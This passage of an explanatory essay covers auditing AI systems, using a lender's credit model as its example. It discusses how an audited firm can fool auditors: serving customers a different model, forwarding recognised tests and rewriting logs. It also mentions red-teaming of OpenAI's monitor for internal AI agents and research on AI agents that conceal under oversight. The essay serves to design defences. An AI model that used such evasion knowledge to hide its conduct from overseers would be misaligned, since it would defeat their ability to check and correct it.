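The threat of losing its licence does not, however, deter an audit company that specialises in easy passes. If all 50 of its clients discriminate and would leave after a fail, honest audits would cost it the whole €5 million, and losing the licence would be no worse. The regulator would also need heavy fines, or a way to identify such companies and check them more often.

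#### Duplicated reports

Comparing an auditor's reports can reveal copied work. Accounting firms already review each other's work, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new guidance for reviewers of SOC 2 audits. If a firm's timetable looks unreasonably short, for example, the reviewer may select about five of its audits, led by different partners, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. A copied report can look sensible on its own, and the guidance warns that reading a single file is often not enough.

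Software could compare all of an auditor's reports instead of five, but comparing their wording will catch only careless copying, because a language model can word the same empty report in 494 different ways. The regulator should compare details that take real work to produce, such as which records the auditor sampled, and then ask a few lenders whether those records exist.

The regulator can also count how often each auditor finds a problem. If one honest audit in five finds at least one, an honest auditor with typical clients has about a 0.1% chance of reporting 30 clean results in a row. An auditor with that record has probably done poor work or had unusually good clients. Good clients are a plausible explanation when lenders choose their auditors, since careful lenders may prefer certain ones. If the regulator instead assigns lenders to auditors at random, the auditors' clients should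 be much alike, so an unusually clean record is a good reason for a re-audit.

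## Inside access, attested software and records the firm cannot alter

Even an auditor that the regulator chooses and pays depends on the audited firm for evidence. Suppose the lender in the earlier example sends the auditor's test applications to a fairer version of its credit model. The lender will pass a black-box audit, because the auditor can't tell that customers' applications go to a different version.

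### From outputs to weights

Internal documents can reveal that the second copy exists. Release notes, bug reports and minutes are better places to look than the technical file, which the lender wrote for outsiders. Staff wrote these records for their own work, and it is hard to keep hundreds of them consistent with a false story. They can also expose a system that the lender left out of the audit's scope, or a public claim that its own managers doubted.

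Request logs show which copy answered each query. The auditor can use them to check whether the test account got the same treatment as customers and to count applicants missing from the lender's report. This works only if the lender has not edited the logs.

Staff can explain what the logs mean. An engineer may know whether traffic from partners goes to an older model for stability or to mislead the auditor, and such testimony is often the best evidence of intent. But many engineers know only their own part of the system, and few will contradict their employer in front of a manager.

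The code contains the rule that picks a copy for each request, just as Volkswagen's firmware contained the outline of the test. An auditor who reads the code doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory or honesty, but must still confirm that the live system runs the same code.

With the weights, the auditor can run the model on its own computers, where the lender can't see or limit the queries or change the answers. The 38,000 queries that would take 79 days through the lender's test account would probably take minutes, because a credit model is small. Goyal and colleagues found that those extra queries help more than looking inside the model when measuring the gap in approval rates. However, a file of weights does not show which model the lender uses for its customers.

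### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits of the leading AI developers into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through a test interface, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
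| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the internals of key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use, staff in several departments | Long-running concealment, hidden systems, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
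| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Entirely new evasion techniques, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the audited model matches the one in service, which could expose the lender's second copy, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. At AAL-3 the auditor should detect most concealment, but assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

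Only AAL-4 is meant to withstand a company that takes every opportunity to cheat, so auditors must also test those assumptions. They would destroy sample chips to look for tampering, inspect sites without notice, and pay bounties to whistleblowers who report hidden computing. The same claims would be checked independently by several teams that the company did not choose and that share no tools or suppliers. Other specialists would try to defeat the verification system. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called AAL-4 not yet feasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Some of them work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would get more work if companies adopted the scheme.

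These prices are for companies with many large models and huge data centres. A lender with one small credit model needs much less, and its auditor can use individual measures from the higher levels, such as an unannounced visit.

### Evaluators inside the AI companies

The leading AI companies have begun to give evaluators much deeper access, though on terms they negotiate themselves. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that it had more direct access and more editorial independence than in earlier work of this kind.

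Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access at the company. Anthropic wrote that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and workspace. Сизов's Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

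#### What METR found and could not publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate, published on 5 November, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews with its staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

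Readers can't check this, because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

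For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. The work had begun in August, which may explain the difference. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. There may have been a good reason, but a company that can withdraw a check partway through still controls the scope of the assessment.

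The access did let METR compare the company's public and private statements, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though less than twofold. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below twofold and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that a speedup above twofold was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

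The public sentence matched the company's best estimate, so it was not false, but it left out most of the uncertainty. Embedded evaluators can evidently criticise their host in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had been blunter about an earlier Anthropic report, writing that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that Anthropic had read too much into a survey on model use.

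Evaluators also have reasons to be gentle. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team had discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR had a colleague without that conflict review the work.

Sending the full report to a regulator would make the public less dependent on the evaluator's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend sharing unredacted reports with boards and, in some cases, regulators. The lender could keep trade secrets out of the published version as long as the auditor sent the complete one directly to the national authority.

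#### Outside tests and conversations with staff

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments in areas such as deception and offensive cybersecurity. Tests like these show what a model can do but reveal little about how the company uses the model or why it made a particular decision.

An evaluator can learn that only if staff feel free to talk. According to Сизов, Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on AI risks.

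Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, so encouraging them to speak may not be enough. The audit contract should therefore state what employees may share and through which channels, let them speak without a manager present, and forbid the firm from punishing anyone who follows those rules.

### Proving which model answered

The lender could give its auditor the weights of a fair model and serve customers with another. Cryptography offers a way to connect the two, in three steps:

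1. The lender commits to a model. It computes a short code from the weights and gives it to the auditor. The lender can't later find different weights that fit the same code.
2. The auditor tests the model behind that code and names the code in its verdict.
3. When the live system decides on a real application, the lender produces evidence that the committed model gave the answer.

The auditor doesn't need this evidence for every decision. If the lender uses another model for a share s of its decisions, and the auditor picks k of them at random after the lender has recorded them all, the chance of catching at least one is

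1 − (1 − s)^k.

For a share of 5%, 60 checks give about a 95% chance. For 1%, it takes about 300.

#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip computes a code from the software it has loaded and signs the code with a key from the manufacturer, producing an attestation. The auditor checks the signature and compares the code with the one from the tested software.

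Attestation takes far less computing than a mathematical proof because the model runs much as usual. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that hardware attestation is available now, but that the protection declared for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This exception matters more in an audit than in ordinary cloud computing. A cloud customer mainly worries about attacks by other people, but an auditor has to worry about the audited firm itself, which may own the machine and keep it in a locked room. The lender's attestation would be more convincing if the lender ran the model on machines controlled by an independent cloud company.

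Protected chips can also let an auditor test a model without the auditor learning its weights or the firm seeing the test questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on H100 chips, but so far only with small systems that serve no customers.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. It lets an auditor check a model's calculation without seeing the weights or having to trust the chip or its owner. The main obstacle has been speed. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* stated in February 2026 that the best methods for language models were still thousands of times slower than running the model normally.

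By November, proving where a response came from took much less computing. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves a response came from a committed model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion for each token. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. Producing a proof takes about 72 times as much computing as producing the answer, or 94 times at the heaviest load.

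Most companies can't afford to prove every answer at that price, but proving one in a thousand adds only about 7% to the computing bill. A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 megabytes, and the auditor can check it in about 17 seconds. For 300 proofs, the auditor needs 5.6 gigabytes of storage and less than an hour and a half. To prove old answers, though, the firm must reproduce them exactly, and Zhang and Chu showed that a different processor or number format can change a decision.

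Published speeds are hard to compare. noze cites one company's figure of 53 tokens per second for a different model. Nobody outside the company could reproduce that figure in August because the company had released nothing to run. FlashProve's code is public, and its developers wrote a formal, machine-checked proof that the protocol accepts only valid claims. They don't promise that the paper, the checked protocol and the running code all match, so a specialist has to compare them by hand.

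#### Fingerprints from inside the model

Statistical checks take less computation. When a language model answers, each layer produces large sets of intermediate numbers, called activations. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider store a compact fingerprint of these numbers. An auditor with its own copy of the model can rerun the request and compare the fingerprints.

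In the experiments, *TOPLOC* detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, and raised no false alarms even across different types of processor. It could therefore catch a firm that passes the audit at one precision and serves customers at another. The method may still fail occasionally, since even no errors in 1,000 trials would be compatible with an error rate of 0.3%. The auditor also needs the weights, which a leading AI developer may refuse to hand over. Comparing only the outputs does not require the weights, but Anthropic calls that unreliable, and a firm that recognises the test can forward it to the model it claims to use.

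#### A firm that runs both models

Researchers have mostly designed these methods against providers that save money by serving a smaller model than the one they advertise. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, describes this threat. Such a provider gains nothing if it has to run the advertised model anyway. But the lender earns €10 million from its unfair decisions, so it would pay to run two models, show the auditor valid evidence from the fair one, and send applicants the decisions of the other.

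The evidence therefore has to cover the decision that the applicant received. The lender could print a reference number in each letter to identify the recorded answer and its proof. An auditor who obtains the letter can then check that the letter, the recorded answer and the proof agree.

### Was it the right system and the right data?

An attestation or proof covers only the software that someone chose to include. Suppose the committed model produces a gap of four percentage points, and a separate rule that rejects anyone who has recently moved house adds another five. Every proof about the model is valid, but applicants still face a nine-point gap. Brundage and colleagues warn that filters, routing rules and other settings around a model can change its behaviour even when the weights stay the same. The auditor has to trace a few applications from the website to the decision letter to find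 out what the proof should cover.

A firm can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it calculated a fairness score correctly from a committed set of records, without revealing anyone's income, but the proof doesn't show that the records are true. If a lender recorded 37 rejected applicants as having withdrawn, the proof would still confirm the calculation. A private query method hides which answers the auditor reads, but it doesn't verify the records either. To find the false entries, the auditor still needs the credit bureau's log and the applicants' letters.

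A valid proof shows that the verdict applies to the model in use, but not that the model is fair or that the auditor asked the right questions. The proof is therefore useful only if the verdict was sound.

### Logs that reveal alterations

Stronger auditing can also lead the firms that still violate the rules to conceal more. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows this effect in a model of AI agents, not firms. Audits therefore need evidence that survives attempts to conceal it.

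An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones unnoticed. A common design links the entries in a chain. For entry number i, the software computes

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

where H is a function that turns any text into a short code, and hᵢ₋₁ is the code of the previous entry. If the lender changes entry 500 from "rejected" to "withdrawn", the code of entry 500 changes, and so do all the later ones.

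Even with the chain, the lender can change an entry and recompute every code from that point on, so someone else has to hold a recent code. If the lender sends the latest code to the regulator every evening, any later change to the entries it covers will produce a mismatch. The code is short and reveals nothing about the applicants. The lender could still rewrite entries before sending the day's code, so a busy system should send codes more often. Everyone who relies on the log should also compare codes, or the lender could keep one log for the regulator and another for its auditor.

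Brundage and colleagues list tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure only at AAL-4. Logging one lender's credit decisions this way is a much smaller job and needs no special hardware, so a lender has little reason to delay it until it can meet the other AAL-4 requirements.

The chain preserves whatever the lender wrote. A rejection that staff enter as a withdrawal on the first day stays in the log as a withdrawal, and a decision that nobody enters leaves no trace. Numbering applications as they arrive helps, because the auditor can look for missing numbers and compare the total with the credit bureau's. A firm can also be unaware of weaknesses in its own monitoring. METR reports that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says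 it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

#### A copy outside the firm

A code held by the regulator can show that a log has changed, but can't restore what the lender deleted. Restoring it requires a full copy held by a third party. The lender's software could send each entry to an independent archive as it makes the decision, so that if the lender claims to have lost a month of logs, they are still available there.

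A copy of every loan decision is also an attractive target for hackers. The lender can encrypt the entries before sending them so that the archive's operator can't read them, but if the lender holds the only key, it could deliberately lose it, just as it might have lost the logs. Splitting the key between the lender's bank and the regulator, so that both parts are needed to open the archive, stops an employee at either one from reading applicants' data alone and stops the lender from deciding whether the archive can be opened. The auditor should open a few random entries every year to check that the archive contains readable records.
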